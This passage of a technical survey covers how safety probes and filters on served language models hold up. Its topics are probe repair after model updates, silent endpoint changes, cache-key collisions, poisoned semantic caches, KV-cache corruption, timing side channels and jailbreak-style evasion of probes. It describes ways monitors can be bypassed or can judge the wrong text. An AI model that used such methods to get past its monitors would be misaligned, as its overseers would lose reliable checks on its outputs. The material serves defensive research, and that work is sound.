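It takes less work to leave the probe as it is and correct its input. Suppose the original model represents a harmful prompt as (3, 0), and the probe's weights are (1, 0), so the score is 3. After fine-tuning, the model represents the same prompt as (0, 3), and the frozen probe's score drops to 0. Swapping the two numbers before applying the probe restores the score to 3.

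Label-free realignment finds a correction of this kind automatically. The provider runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts each new hidden state x′ into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then computes

s = w · (A x′) + b

One matrix per layer serves every probe that reads that layer. Duan tried this on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For the personal-information probes, the best AUROC after realignment was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matrices fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, which suggests that the method was recovering a real correspondence between the two models.

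The provider needs the old model, or its stored hidden states, to fit the matrix. It should then check the repaired probe's recall at the live threshold, because the repair results are reported only as AUROC, which doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold.

### Probes that carry over to another model

Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the repair by making the probe less dependent on any one model's internal coordinates. They choose a fixed set of several hundred examples, called anchors, and describe each new message by how close it is to each of them. If u is the hidden state for the message and v the one for an anchor, the measure is the angle between them:

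s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

With 300 anchors, the probe's input is a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model's hidden states. The main version joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so developers don't have to pick a layer.

In the quantization tests, these probes combined six layers and lost at most 0.3 points of AUROC. After fine-tuning, they lost 0.1 to 1.2 points in the larger Qwen model and 3.3 to 4.2 in the smaller one, always less than standard probes did. A single-layer version was less reliable and did worse than standard probes in several tests on the larger model.

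The same probe can even work on an unrelated model without new labels, though less well. On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, the average AUROC was 94.9 for probes used on their own model and 86.4 for probes transferred from another. In a related test in which models judged their own answers, transferring the probe reduced AUROC from 99.8 to 89.0 and recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 99.5% to 76.0%. Few services could tolerate that many false alarms, so a transferred probe is better suited to temporary use until the provider can train a new one.

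### Detecting unannounced changes

All these tests depend on somebody knowing that the model has changed. A company that rents a model from a hosting firm may not know, and even a provider can deploy the wrong version by mistake. Outsiders can check for changes by sending an endpoint the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers.

The system that Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* checks whether an endpoint has changed by sending it 800 short requests at a time. It converts the answers into vectors and tests whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. When the researchers switched a Qwen model from BF16 to eight bits, the next hourly check detected the change. A slight change in the randomness setting took 18 checks to detect.

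In a November 2025 comparison of live services hosting Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot, Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's registered a change. A change doesn't have to involve quantization. When the system flagged the host Parasail that December, the company confirmed it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to a model behind an API using only a one-letter prompt and one token of output. The method uses log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each of the leading candidates for that token. These vary slightly from run to run, so the method compares averages over several requests. In tests on open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one endpoint hourly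 would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

One study tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found likely changes at many of them, including nine changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The researchers couldn't determine what had changed. Their method also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter revealed.

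Someone with a trusted copy of the model can check the number format more directly. The main method in *DiFR* replays an answer on the trusted copy with the same random seed and measures how much the chosen tokens differ from the expected ones. It detected four-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. A second method compares compressed activations and needed two tokens, but the host has to supply the activations. A provider could use either method to confirm that every machine in its fleet runs the version it tested.

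Leshin and colleagues point out that after a silent change, earlier safety tests and guardrails may no longer apply. A fingerprint can't show whether the probe or the refusals have degraded, so its practical use is to trigger tests of both.

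## Whether cached state can be trusted to match the text

A server identifies stored state by a cache key, a short label computed from the text, and normally doesn't check the text itself before reusing the state. If two different texts get the same key, the server may answer one request using the state it computed for the other. All the remedies for missing activations, such as saving probe scores with each cached block, depend on the keys identifying the right text.

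### Four rules for a cache

Wu and colleagues describe a cache key as the result of two steps. Serialization, S, turns the input d and its metadata m into a string of bytes. A hash function, H, then turns those bytes and an optional tenant identifier, id, into the key:

k = H(S(d, m), id)

The server looks for k among its stored keys and returns whatever is filed under it. Wu and colleagues set four rules for this process. A deliberately bad recipe cache can illustrate them. The cache removes the spaces from a request, adds up the letters' positions in the alphabet (a = 1, b = 2 and so on), and files the recipe under the total. If it finds no exact match, it returns the recipe for the most similar request.

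| Rule | What goes wrong in the recipe cache | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound serialization: only equivalent inputs may produce the same bytes | "no table salt" and "notable salt" both become "notablesalt" | keep the spaces |
| Separate namespaces: different tenants must get different keys | two restaurants ask for "our house soup" and get the same recipe | include the restaurant's name in the key |
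| Collision-resistant keys: different bytes must get different keys | "fig soup" and "pea soup" match, because "fig" and "pea" both add up to 22 | use a cryptographic hash function |
| Safe retrieval: the server may return only a genuine match | a request for soup without nuts gets the recipe for soup with nuts | require an exact match, or check the answer before returning it |

No hash function can fully satisfy the third rule, because there are more possible texts than keys, so some texts must share a key. A cryptographic hash function makes these collisions so hard to find that nobody can produce one in practice.

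In vLLM, the key for each block of text is a hash of the previous block's key, the tokens in the block, and anything else that affects the result. vLLM's documentation lists a fine-tuning adapter, an image and a cache salt as examples. Including the previous key ensures that a match covers every token from the first. If the key omits a detail such as the adapter, text processed with different adapters can share a key, however good the hash function is. Song and colleagues addressed this fault.

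Wu and colleagues found widely used serving programs that broke these rules, and showed that the consequences included content getting past automated checks.

### Why accidental collisions were not the problem

A weak hash function can work for years without a visible error. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, estimates that a vLLM server with 50,000 cached messages averaging 300 tokens would have one accidental collision per trillion requests.

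The estimate follows from the size of the key. Python's built-in hash function, which vLLM used at the time, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. With 16 tokens per block, the cached messages fill about 940,000 blocks, and each new message adds about 19 more to compare with them. The chance of a collision per request is therefore roughly

940,000 × 19 / (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1 / (1 trillion)

This calculation assumes that the keys are effectively random. But after a change in Python 3.12, one of the values vLLM used to compute keys became a predictable constant, so someone could look for collisions in advance. The developers fixed this in vLLM 0.7.2 by starting from a value that changes each time the server runs.

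The fault's official severity rating is low, at 2.6 out of 10. Wu and colleagues were more worried, because each attack in tests on their own servers cost less than a dollar in computing. The two assessments are compatible, because finding a collision was cheap but an attacker also had to share a cache with the victim, know which prompts were in use, and get an entry into the cache before ordinary traffic filled the same place.

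### Five defenses and what they cost

Wu and colleagues proposed five defenses. Three make exact cache keys more reliable, and two are for semantic caches, which match questions by meaning.

Adding a secret random value to the key calculation takes almost no extra computing. An attacker can then no longer search for collisions offline and has to send requests to the live service. Wu and colleagues estimate that this raises the cost of a collision to about $88 million, or roughly a trillion messages of 400 tokens at 20 cents per million tokens. Servers that share a cache also have to share the secret value.

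A cryptographic hash function gives stronger protection. With SHA-256, finding any two colliding inputs takes about 2¹²⁸ calculations, far more than any computer can do. SHA-256 is slower than the function it replaced, but the difference is small compared with the time needed to process a prompt. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a developer measured 3.64 milliseconds to hash 50,000 tokens with SHA-256 and 0.83 with the old function. In Shewale and colleagues' tests, processing much shorter prompts without caching took hundreds of milliseconds.

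Secure serialization includes everything that distinguishes one input from another. Wu and colleagues convert every image to one color format and add its dimensions to the data the server hashes.

The recommended defenses for semantic caches are a better embedding model, which converts text into vectors for comparison, and a language model that checks each match. The best embedding model tested made fewer bad matches while the cache was small, but cost 6.5 times as much as the cheapest. The language model reduced the average success rate of attacks from 66% to 27%, but added 0.2 to 3 seconds to the wait for the first token, which cancels out much of the benefit of a cache.

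### Which programs have fixes

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to seven projects, and all but OpenPPL had confirmed the faults by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. TensorRT-LLM adopted their method of serializing images.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025), from the international list of known vulnerabilities, covers vLLM's image keys, which had left out details such as an image's dimensions. A May 2025 assessment in the record, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed no exploitation. *CVE-2025-1953* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a low-severity fault in AIBrix, a program for running language models on many machines.

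Two related faults have turned up since. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) reports a weak hash function in LMCache, and OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026) reports a fault in a hash function in SGLang's cache handler that can disrupt the service. According to both records, the severity is 1.1 out of 10 and an attacker needs local access to the machine, so an ordinary customer could not use either fault remotely.

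| Program | Fault | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, text | predictable keys | random starting value since 0.7.2; SHA-256 by default since 0.11 |
| vLLM, images | incomplete description of the image | fixed in 0.9.0 |
| AIBrix | insufficiently random keys | fixed in 0.3.0 |
| GPTCache | unsafe matches between similar questions | optional check by a language model |
| LMCache | weak hash function | fixed in 0.5.5 |
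| SGLang | fault in a cache hash function | awaiting acceptance on 28 October 2026 |

vLLM's developers moved gradually. vLLM's earlier documentation recommended SHA-256 for servers with several tenants, but operators had to turn it on themselves. It is now the default. Operators can still choose a faster, non-cryptographic function, though the documentation warns that collisions could leak private information between tenants.

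LangChain's *Insecure Cache Algorithms* warns that the company's popular toolkit by default computes keys for cached answers with SHA-1, an older hash function for which an attacker could construct collisions. Developers can choose a stronger function, but LangChain has kept SHA-1 as the default for now to avoid breaking existing applications.

There is little evidence about closed commercial services, because outsiders generally don't know which hash functions and serialization methods OpenAI or Google use. A provider can check its own code against the four rules far more easily than a customer can infer from the model's answers whether the code follows them.

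### When the filter and the probe judge different texts

Suppose a customer submits contract A for a summary, but a faulty cache match makes the server load state from contract B. A text filter on the prompt checks contract A, but the model attends to the cached state, so its summary draws on contract B. A probe on the last token also receives a hidden state that reflects B.

The two monitors may then disagree even if both work perfectly. A provider could easily mistake this for ordinary disagreement, since probes and text classifiers tend to err on different exchanges. Combining their scores makes sense only if both scores are for the same text.

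In this example, the probe is more informative about what the model is doing, and the filter about what the customer sent. A filter on the answer would provide further evidence, but it might not flag a harmless summary of the wrong contract.

Such a mismatch is of limited use to a customer who wants a harmful answer, but it is a greater risk for automated reviewers that are themselves language models. If a reviewer's cached state belongs to another document, its approval applies to that document, but the service publishes or acts on the one the reviewer was supposed to check. A provider should apply the four rules to its monitors' caches as strictly as to the main model's.

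Saved probe scores raise a similar problem. If the server keeps the scores and the attention state in separate stores with different keys, the score could belong to one text and the state to another. Storing both in a single entry under one key avoids this. A bad match would still return both from the wrong text, but the score would at least describe what the model used.

A provider can also guard against collisions by saving the tokens with each block and comparing them whenever a cache key matches. The tokens take 64 bytes for a 16-token block, at four bytes each, while the attention keys and values for the same block on Qwen3-8B take about 2.4 megabytes. SGLang's text cache already does something similar by searching a tree of the tokens themselves, and Wu and colleagues list it as free of prefix collisions. Comparing tokens would not catch a missing image description or a damaged block,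 and even a correct match can leave activations unread by the monitor.

The provider could catch a wider range of faults by rerunning a small sample of requests without the cache and comparing the last token's hidden state between the two runs. In the *ProbeX* tests, this hidden state was almost unchanged when the cached state was correct. Cached state from an unrelated text would probably change it by much more than rounding does.

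### Caches that reuse whole answers

A prefix cache lets the model reuse part of its earlier computation, but the model still writes a new answer. A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for similar questions. It converts each new question into a vector with an embedding model and looks for a stored question whose vector is close enough. If it finds one, it returns the old answer without running the main model. Developers usually add semantic caches at the application level with tools such as GPTCache, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer or recommend them to cloud customers.

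An activation probe can't monitor an answer served from a semantic cache, because the main model doesn't run. A probe may have checked the answer when the model first wrote it, but the model was then responding to someone else's question. The provider can still run a text filter on the stored answer together with the new question.

Semantic caches make the safe-retrieval rule hard to satisfy because they are meant to accept inexact matches. Someone can write a question that resembles a common one but leads the model to give a bad answer, which the cache may then return to other people. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the beginning of the answer as well as the question.

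When LaCache finds a similar stored question, it generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored one. If x is the new question, x′ the stored one, and f₂₀ the first 20 tokens of an answer, the system reuses the stored answer only if

sim(x, x′) ≥ τ₁ and sim(f₂₀(x), f₂₀(x′)) ≥ τ₂

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds set using harmless questions. In the recipe example, a new answer about soup without nuts might begin by frying onions, while the stored one begins by toasting walnuts. The openings don't match, so the system writes a new answer.

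An attacker fully controls the wording of a question but has much less control over how the model answers it. Liang and colleagues prove that LaCache detects an attack with high probability, assuming that the planted answer differs clearly from the genuine one and that the difference already shows in the opening tokens. They measured both assumptions on real answers, and the first held for more than 95% of pairs.

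They then compared LaCache with three other defenses on four kinds of attack, using one Qwen model. The middle column of the table covers only cases where the model had already produced the attacker's intended answer. The last column gives the share of harmless rephrased questions that the cache still answered.

| Defense | Planted answers that reached the victim | Harmless questions answered from the cache |
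|---|---|---|
| None | 80–97% | 100% |
| Filtering out unnatural wording | 65–97% | 95% |
| Checking question and answer together for unnatural wording | 41–72% | 95% |
| A language model judging the question | 1–87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0–14% | 93% |

The language model worked almost perfectly on one kind of attack but failed on most examples of another, so testing only the first would have greatly overstated how well it worked. LaCache was the most consistent. Liang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the additional check and tried to satisfy it. They tried two methods 200 times each; one succeeded four times and the other never did.

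LaCache's main weakness, which follows from the second assumption, is that it can't detect an answer that starts correctly and goes wrong after the opening. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 17% of attempts. In most of those cases the victim would first have read the genuine answer, often followed by text that contradicted it. The proof also doesn't cover misinformation that stays close in meaning to the true answer.

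The check took 69 milliseconds per question when a small draft model generated the opening, compared with 109 without the draft model. Across four combinations of cache use and answer length, LaCache kept an estimated 73 to 97% of the compute savings of an unprotected semantic cache. This overhead seems reasonable for most applications, though keeping a separate cache for each customer already prevents customers from planting answers for one another.

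### Faults that need deeper access

An ordinary customer can exploit a weak cache key only by sending requests. Most other research on corrupted cache state studies attackers with more access. Sound keys offer little protection against those attackers because the damage happens after the server has chosen the right entry.

Some faults can occur without an attacker. VulDB's *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, a report submitted by a user, describes a server that didn't clear blocks of cache memory before giving them to new requests. One customer's conversation could then influence, or even appear in, another's answer. The user reproduced the fault in all ten runs. Positive Technologies' *CVE-2026-7141* names a patch and rates the fault as difficult to exploit. It lists only versions before 0.19.0 as affected, which conflicts with the user's report of the fault in 0.19.0,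 so operators should check for the patch rather than rely on the version number.

An attacker who can read and write the cache in storage, or while it moves between pieces of hardware, could change the cached state directly. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) assume such an attacker. They asked four Qwen models about making espresso and replaced part of the cached state with state from a text about the life of stars. The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, and in all 64 the state had been replaced in every layer. Runs of that kind appear to have made up a third of the total, so about 59% of them succeeded. In other runs the model stayed on topic or produced repetitive nonsense.

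The visible prompt did not change, so a prompt filter would have had nothing to detect. A provider that moves cached state between machines could cryptographically sign each block and verify the signature on arrival. The usual access controls matter more, since someone with enough access to alter cached state could probably interfere with the monitor as well.

Hardware faults can also corrupt the cache. In the single-bit tests in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, errors at 13 of the 16 bit positions in a BF16 number changed the model's text but left it coherent, so such a fault may go unnoticed. Every request that shares a corrupted cache block reads the damaged copy. The researchers injected the errors themselves, so the tests show how serious a fault could be but not how likely one is.

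In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) examined the table that records which memory blocks belong to each request. An error in this table can direct one request to another customer's state while the stored keys and values remain intact. They tested the effect on 248 medical questions with seven small models and had five language models grade the answers. Depending on the model and grader, 5 to 41% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than the original answers while still appearing to fit the patient's question.

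The researchers also caused such errors physically through Rowhammer, an effect in which heavy use of one row of memory changes bits in nearby rows. The planned error produced the expected answer in 11 of 20 trials. The attacker's program ran on the same machine as the model, on hardware known to be susceptible. The researchers also used privileged software and paused the server to help the attack, and they did not carry out the complete attack on a graphics processor. A customer who can only send text to a hosted service cannot run programs on its machines or pause its server.

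Wang and colleagues reported the problem to vLLM and SGLang on 15 September 2026 and to Sonar, a related serving program, nine days later. vLLM and Sonar have since produced patches that keep a separate record of which blocks the server assigned to each request and reject any entry that doesn't match. Both patches stopped the errors in the researchers' tests, though they add some work during inference. A provider can also give customers who don't trust one another separate instances of the serving program, each with its own cache.

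## What cache timing reveals and whether it can be hidden

A cache that customers share can leak information even if it always returns the right state, because the speed of one customer's answer depends partly on what others have recently sent.

### Why a hit is faster

Before a model can begin its answer, the server has to process every prompt token that isn't in the cache. For a prompt with nothing cached, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, model the wait for the first token as

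a + bL

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt, a is a fixed overhead and b is the time per token. If the first h tokens are in the cache, the server saves roughly b × h. With an overhead of 20 milliseconds and 0.07 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take 90 milliseconds from scratch and 34 with 800 tokens cached. Real savings are of this size. On an Nvidia L40S processor, Sun and Xiao measured 68 milliseconds for 1,024 cached tokens and about 300 for 4,096.

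Pennas and colleagues compared the timing of cache hits and misses for models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The gap grew with the length of the shared prefix, which raises h, and with the size of the model, which raises b. It was smaller on an H100 than on the older A100 because the H100 recomputes missing tokens faster. For the smallest model, recomputing took so little time that hits and misses looked alike.

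The gap also shrank as the server got busier. A hit in the example above saves 56 milliseconds, but if other requests add anywhere from zero to 500 milliseconds of waiting, a single measurement reveals little about whether there was a hit. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations did not measure how reliable the signal is at different loads, so their success rates may not carry over to a busy service.

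### What leaks

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to show that this difference in speed exposes other people's prompts. A second group independently reported the problem to SGLang's developers in the same week of September 2024. Both cached attention state and semantic caches leaked. One early proposal was to share cached text only in runs of several tokens, which forced an attacker to make more guesses but also made each correct guess easier to recognize.

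An unusually fast answer means somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. It doesn't identify the sender, and the signal lasts only until the server discards the cached text. But revealing that someone asked about a particular patient or an unannounced merger can still do harm. With repeated guesses, an attacker may also recover text they didn't know in advance. Pennas and colleagues used an automated detector to estimate that 19 to 27% of the prompts in three datasets of chat and assistant logs contained personal information.

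Sun and Xiao measure the leak by the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

Cache timing compromises privacy, but it doesn't reveal a monitor's verdict. Whether a prompt hits the cache depends on its text and on what the server has stored, not on the probe's score or threshold. No published study appears to link cache timing to a safety classifier. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports the nearest finding, that a program running on the same machine could infer from hardware timing whether a model had refused someone's request.

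### Separate caches

The simplest defence is to stop customers from sharing cached blocks. The server can do this by including a value called a cache salt in the key of a prompt's first block, which changes all the later keys too. Customers with different salts can't match each other's blocks, but each can still reuse their own.

The slowdown from giving customers separate caches depends on how much they would have shared. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier research in which 9 to 60% of requests shared a prefix with the same user's earlier requests, and up to 30% shared one with other users' requests. When Yan and Zhang sent ordinary public prompts from 500 simulated users to a 14-billion-parameter model, separate caches raised the median wait for the first token by 44 to 46%. The slowdown can be far greater with long shared prompts. In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found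 that the wait for the first token after a 10,000-token prompt could be up to 14 times as long without sharing.

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) proposes adding the salt later in the prompt, where a customer's own text departs from a shared template. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit of caching, based on a simulation that uses timings measured on an A100. In those measurements, a cached prompt produced its first token in 22% of the usual time. Sun and Xiao point out that a customer could still find out whether someone else had used a particular template.

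### Sharing only part of the cache

Other systems try to share harmless text and keep private text separate. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes SafeKV, which keeps each new block private until a series of privacy detectors has cleared it. A small detector worked well on short prompts with obvious personal details, but its accuracy fell to roughly 50% on longer prompts where context mattered. Using a strong language model raised accuracy above 90%, but the system then has to run that model as well.

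CachePrune decides token by token what to share. It marks names, account numbers and other sensitive tokens, and shares the stored state for the rest, even if the shared text appears at different places in two prompts. In a dataset of search questions with retrieved passages, users had written only 8.8% of the average prompt, and a detector marked 0.2% of it as sensitive. With so much text to share, CachePrune produced the first token up to 4.5 times sooner than a system without sharing.

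The defense does not protect sensitive tokens that its detector misses, because they go into the shared cache. An attacker may also be able to guess hidden details from the surrounding text. In the developers' tests, such an attack recovered 2.2% of the hidden information exactly and 6.4% in substance.

CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses a block instead of what it contains. The server records which customer created each block. When a second customer hits the block, the server serves the hit as usual but flags the block, and later requests from other customers can't reuse the text beyond it. The system relaxes this protection when hits and misses take too similar a time to tell apart. Compared with full isolation, it reused up to 70% more cached state and cut latency by up to 30%.

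However, CacheSolidarity serves the first cache hit normally, and one hit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Sun and Xiao detected that hit with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked information, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because they depend on what another customer has sent. Sun and Xiao fixed a bug in the published code before these tests and kept the protection on throughout, so neither the bug nor disabled protection explains the result.

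### Sharing everything and delaying the answer

A provider could instead share the whole cache and hide the difference in speed. Random delays are a poor way to do this, because they have to be much longer than the difference they hide. In Sun and Xiao's tests, the advantage fell to 0.1 only when the average delay was 9 to 16 times that difference, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. Few customers would accept delays that are longer than the time the cache saves.

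Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, delays answers only when it detects guessing. For each sensitive opening, it counts how many different continuations a customer tries. A doctor asking about one patient's record tries few, while someone guessing at unknown text tries many. Mirage sends answers without delay until the count reaches a limit.

For prompts above the limit, the gateway that passes answers to customers holds each answer until almost any uncached prompt of the same length would have produced its first token. It does this for both cache hits and misses, and it delays every token in an answer by the same amount so that the gaps between tokens don't change. The graphics processor handles other requests in the meantime.

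With Mirage, the first request for a sensitive prompt on Llama-3-8B took 150 milliseconds, almost exactly as long as with no defence. Under attack, the same request took 418 milliseconds. Mirage reduced the success rates of three published attacks to 0.4% or less, although one of them had succeeded in 92% of cases on an undefended 14-billion-parameter model. At a high request rate, a server with Mirage completed about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches.

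| Defence | What customers share | Reported cost or saving | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salt per account | nothing | first token 44–46% later on a 14-billion-parameter model | text sent by other users of the same account |
| A salt after the template | shared templates | an estimated 93% of the caching benefit kept | which templates are in use |
| CachePrune | tokens judged harmless | first token up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing | sensitive tokens that the detector misses |
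| CacheSolidarity | blocks that the server hasn't flagged | up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than isolation | the first hit, and the flags |
| Mirage | everything | about 1.6 times the throughput of isolation | answers sent before the limit |

The developers of each system chose their own models, prompts and baselines, so the figures in different rows aren't directly comparable.

### A provable defence and a proof of its limits

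Mirage keeps the cache shared, and Yan and Zhang call it a provable defence. In the same month, Sun and Xiao proved that customers can't benefit from one another's cached text without also receiving a signal about it. Neither paper discusses the other. Both proofs can be correct, because they use different definitions of a leak.

Yan and Zhang consider an attacker who wants to recover unknown text. If the text has H bits of uncertainty and each answer's timing reveals at most C bits, the attacker needs roughly

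H / C

answers at a minimum. A secret with a million equally likely values has about 20 bits, so at one bit per answer the attacker needs at least 20 answers. Once Mirage starts delaying, C is no larger than δ, a measure of how much the timing of hits still differs from that of misses. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06, which raises the minimum to more than 300 answers. They argue that the server would probably discard the text before an attacker got that far.

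The guarantee holds only if every guess counts towards the same limit, the attacker has already reached that limit, and the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token's timing does. δ is estimated from measurements, and a better classifier could raise the estimate. In tests using different features of the token timing, the researchers' classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

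Sun and Xiao's definition is stricter. It compares two situations that differ only in whether one customer sent a certain text or random text of the same length. An observer may use everything about their own requests, including timing, content, errors and bills. The service leaks nothing if all of this has the same probabilities in both situations. Otherwise, ε is the largest advantage that any observer within ordinary rate limits can get in telling the two situations apart.

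Suppose that k other accounts have sent the text, and replace it with random text in one account after another. By the definition of ε, each replacement shifts the probabilities of what a given customer observes by at most ε, so k replacements shift them by at most kε. After the last one, no other account has sent the text and the customer can't benefit from it. Whatever benefit they had before must therefore fit within that total shift. For a benefit that can vary only within a range R, such as a waiting time capped at R milliseconds, this gives

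average benefit ≤ R × k × ε

With a cap of 1,000 milliseconds, five other accounts and an ε of 0.01, other people's text can save the customer at most 50 milliseconds on average. If ε is zero, it can't save the customer any time, though the provider can still benefit by skipping the computation.

The bound is much weaker for popular text. With 100 other accounts and the same ε, it rises to the full 1,000 milliseconds and so has no effect. The bound restricts sharing most for text that only a few customers have sent, which is also the text most likely to be private.

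The proof holds however the provider caches text, schedules requests or uses customer identities, so a cleverer design can't avoid its conclusion. But it assumes the length of the victim's answers is fixed and the content of those answers doesn't affect when the victim sends later requests. It also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, where the processing time can depend on the text.

| | Mirage | Sun and Xiao's theorem |
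|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | unknown text, through many guesses | a yes-or-no answer about a known text |
| What the attacker observes | the timing of answers to the guesses | everything about all of their own requests |
| When the limit on leakage applies | after the guesses pass a limit | from the first request |
| What the proof bounds | the information in each delayed answer | the benefit from other accounts' text |

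### What the theorem means for Mirage

Mirage answers a first visit in 150 milliseconds, while a fully protected answer would take 417. The customer gets a faster answer but can also measure the difference. Yan and Zhang accept this and don't claim to hide everything in the first few answers. They reason, correctly, that one answer helps little in recovering a long unknown text, but it may be enough for an attacker to check whether someone has sent a text the attacker already knows.

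Delaying the answer to a cache hit also doesn't hide the hit's effect on the timing of other requests. Serving programs normally start the next piece of work as soon as the last one ends, so when a hit skips some computation, the requests queued behind it finish earlier, even if the gateway holds back the hit's answer. Sun and Xiao tested an idealized defence in which the answer to a hit was indistinguishable from the answer to a miss. The timing of other requests still gave an attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.

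They didn't test Mirage, but it would probably leak in the same way, because it deliberately frees the processor for other requests and gets most of its throughput gain from doing so. A direct test would be stronger evidence than this argument.

Sun and Xiao ran their experiments on their own servers, and the attack may be harder on a commercial service. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the attacker's advantage fell from at least 0.98 at a quarter of the server's capacity to about 0.45 at half. At high load, the server discarded the victim's cached text before the attacker could detect it. A provider can't rely on high load for protection, though, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period.

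A server could in principle share a cache between customers without any leak. It would have to work out when each answer would have been ready if every hit on another customer's text had been a miss, and hold the answer until then. Sun and Xiao prove that this works on a single copy of the serving program with exact timers and batch-invariant kernels.

The provider would gain only idle processor time, which might save some energy. It would also have to add a small safety margin to every step that might contain a hit, because it can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a busy server these margins would use up the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

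Separate caches are therefore the safer choice for customers who don't trust one another. Mirage could still help within a group that has agreed to share a cache, by making it much harder to recover other people's text at scale.

### Where providers draw the line

The major providers now keep customers' caches separate, but they draw the boundary in different places. OpenAI doesn't share caches across organizations or reuse them across regions. On Anthropic's own API, even workspaces in the same organization have separate caches, according to its *prompt caching* documentation. Microsoft separates caches by Azure subscription, according to its own *prompt caching* documentation.

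Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* describes a cache for Gemini models that is on by default and separate for each project. Customers can turn it off. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a second, durable cache that is also on by default for supported models.

| Service | Who can share a cache | How long cached text lasts |
|---|---|---|
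| OpenAI | one organization, within a region | at least 30 minutes by default on recent models |
| Claude through Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | one workspace | 5 minutes by default, or an hour |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Google Cloud | one organization | 5 minutes by default, or an hour |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, in-memory cache | one project | 24 hours |
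| OpenAI models on Azure, in-memory cache | one subscription | usually 5 to 10 minutes after the last use, at most an hour |

These boundaries don't separate people who use the same account. A company that builds a chatbot on a commercial model may send all its users' requests through one account, and those users could then share a cache without knowing it. Sun and Xiao report that they and other researchers have seen relay services, which resell access to models, merge their clients' identities in this way.

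The provider can't fix this alone, because it sees one account and doesn't know which of the people behind it trust one another. The company that runs the application does know, and it can tell the provider which users to keep separate. OpenAI lets developers give each customer a separate cache key and recommends doing so to protect against people testing for one another's prompts. vLLM accepts a salt with each request for the same purpose.

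## How well probes hold up against adversarial inputs

A customer who can get past a probe by rewording a request doesn't need to exploit caching, batching or quantization. Rewording takes no knowledge of the serving software and doesn't depend on what is in the cache. Published error rates suggest that, for a probe used alone, difficult prompts are a much bigger weakness than rounding, which changed the verdict on fewer than one prompt in a thousand.

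### How Google tested its probes

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published tests of monitors meant to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

The researchers tested the probes on five sets of attacks. One contained short requests that security experts wrote and labeled. Three others placed harmful requests in very long prompts, built up to them over several turns of conversation, or applied known jailbreaks to them. For the fifth set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request to disguise it, and the researchers checked that the resulting answer was still harmful. They measured false alarms on four harmless sets: ordinary coding prompts, legitimate security questions, security conversations that never turned malicious,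 and coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The researchers deliberately tested the probes on data that differed from the training data. Most of the probes were trained without long prompts or jailbreaks, and only 41 of their 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. The researchers trained each probe design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

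| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten | False alarms, ordinary coding | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
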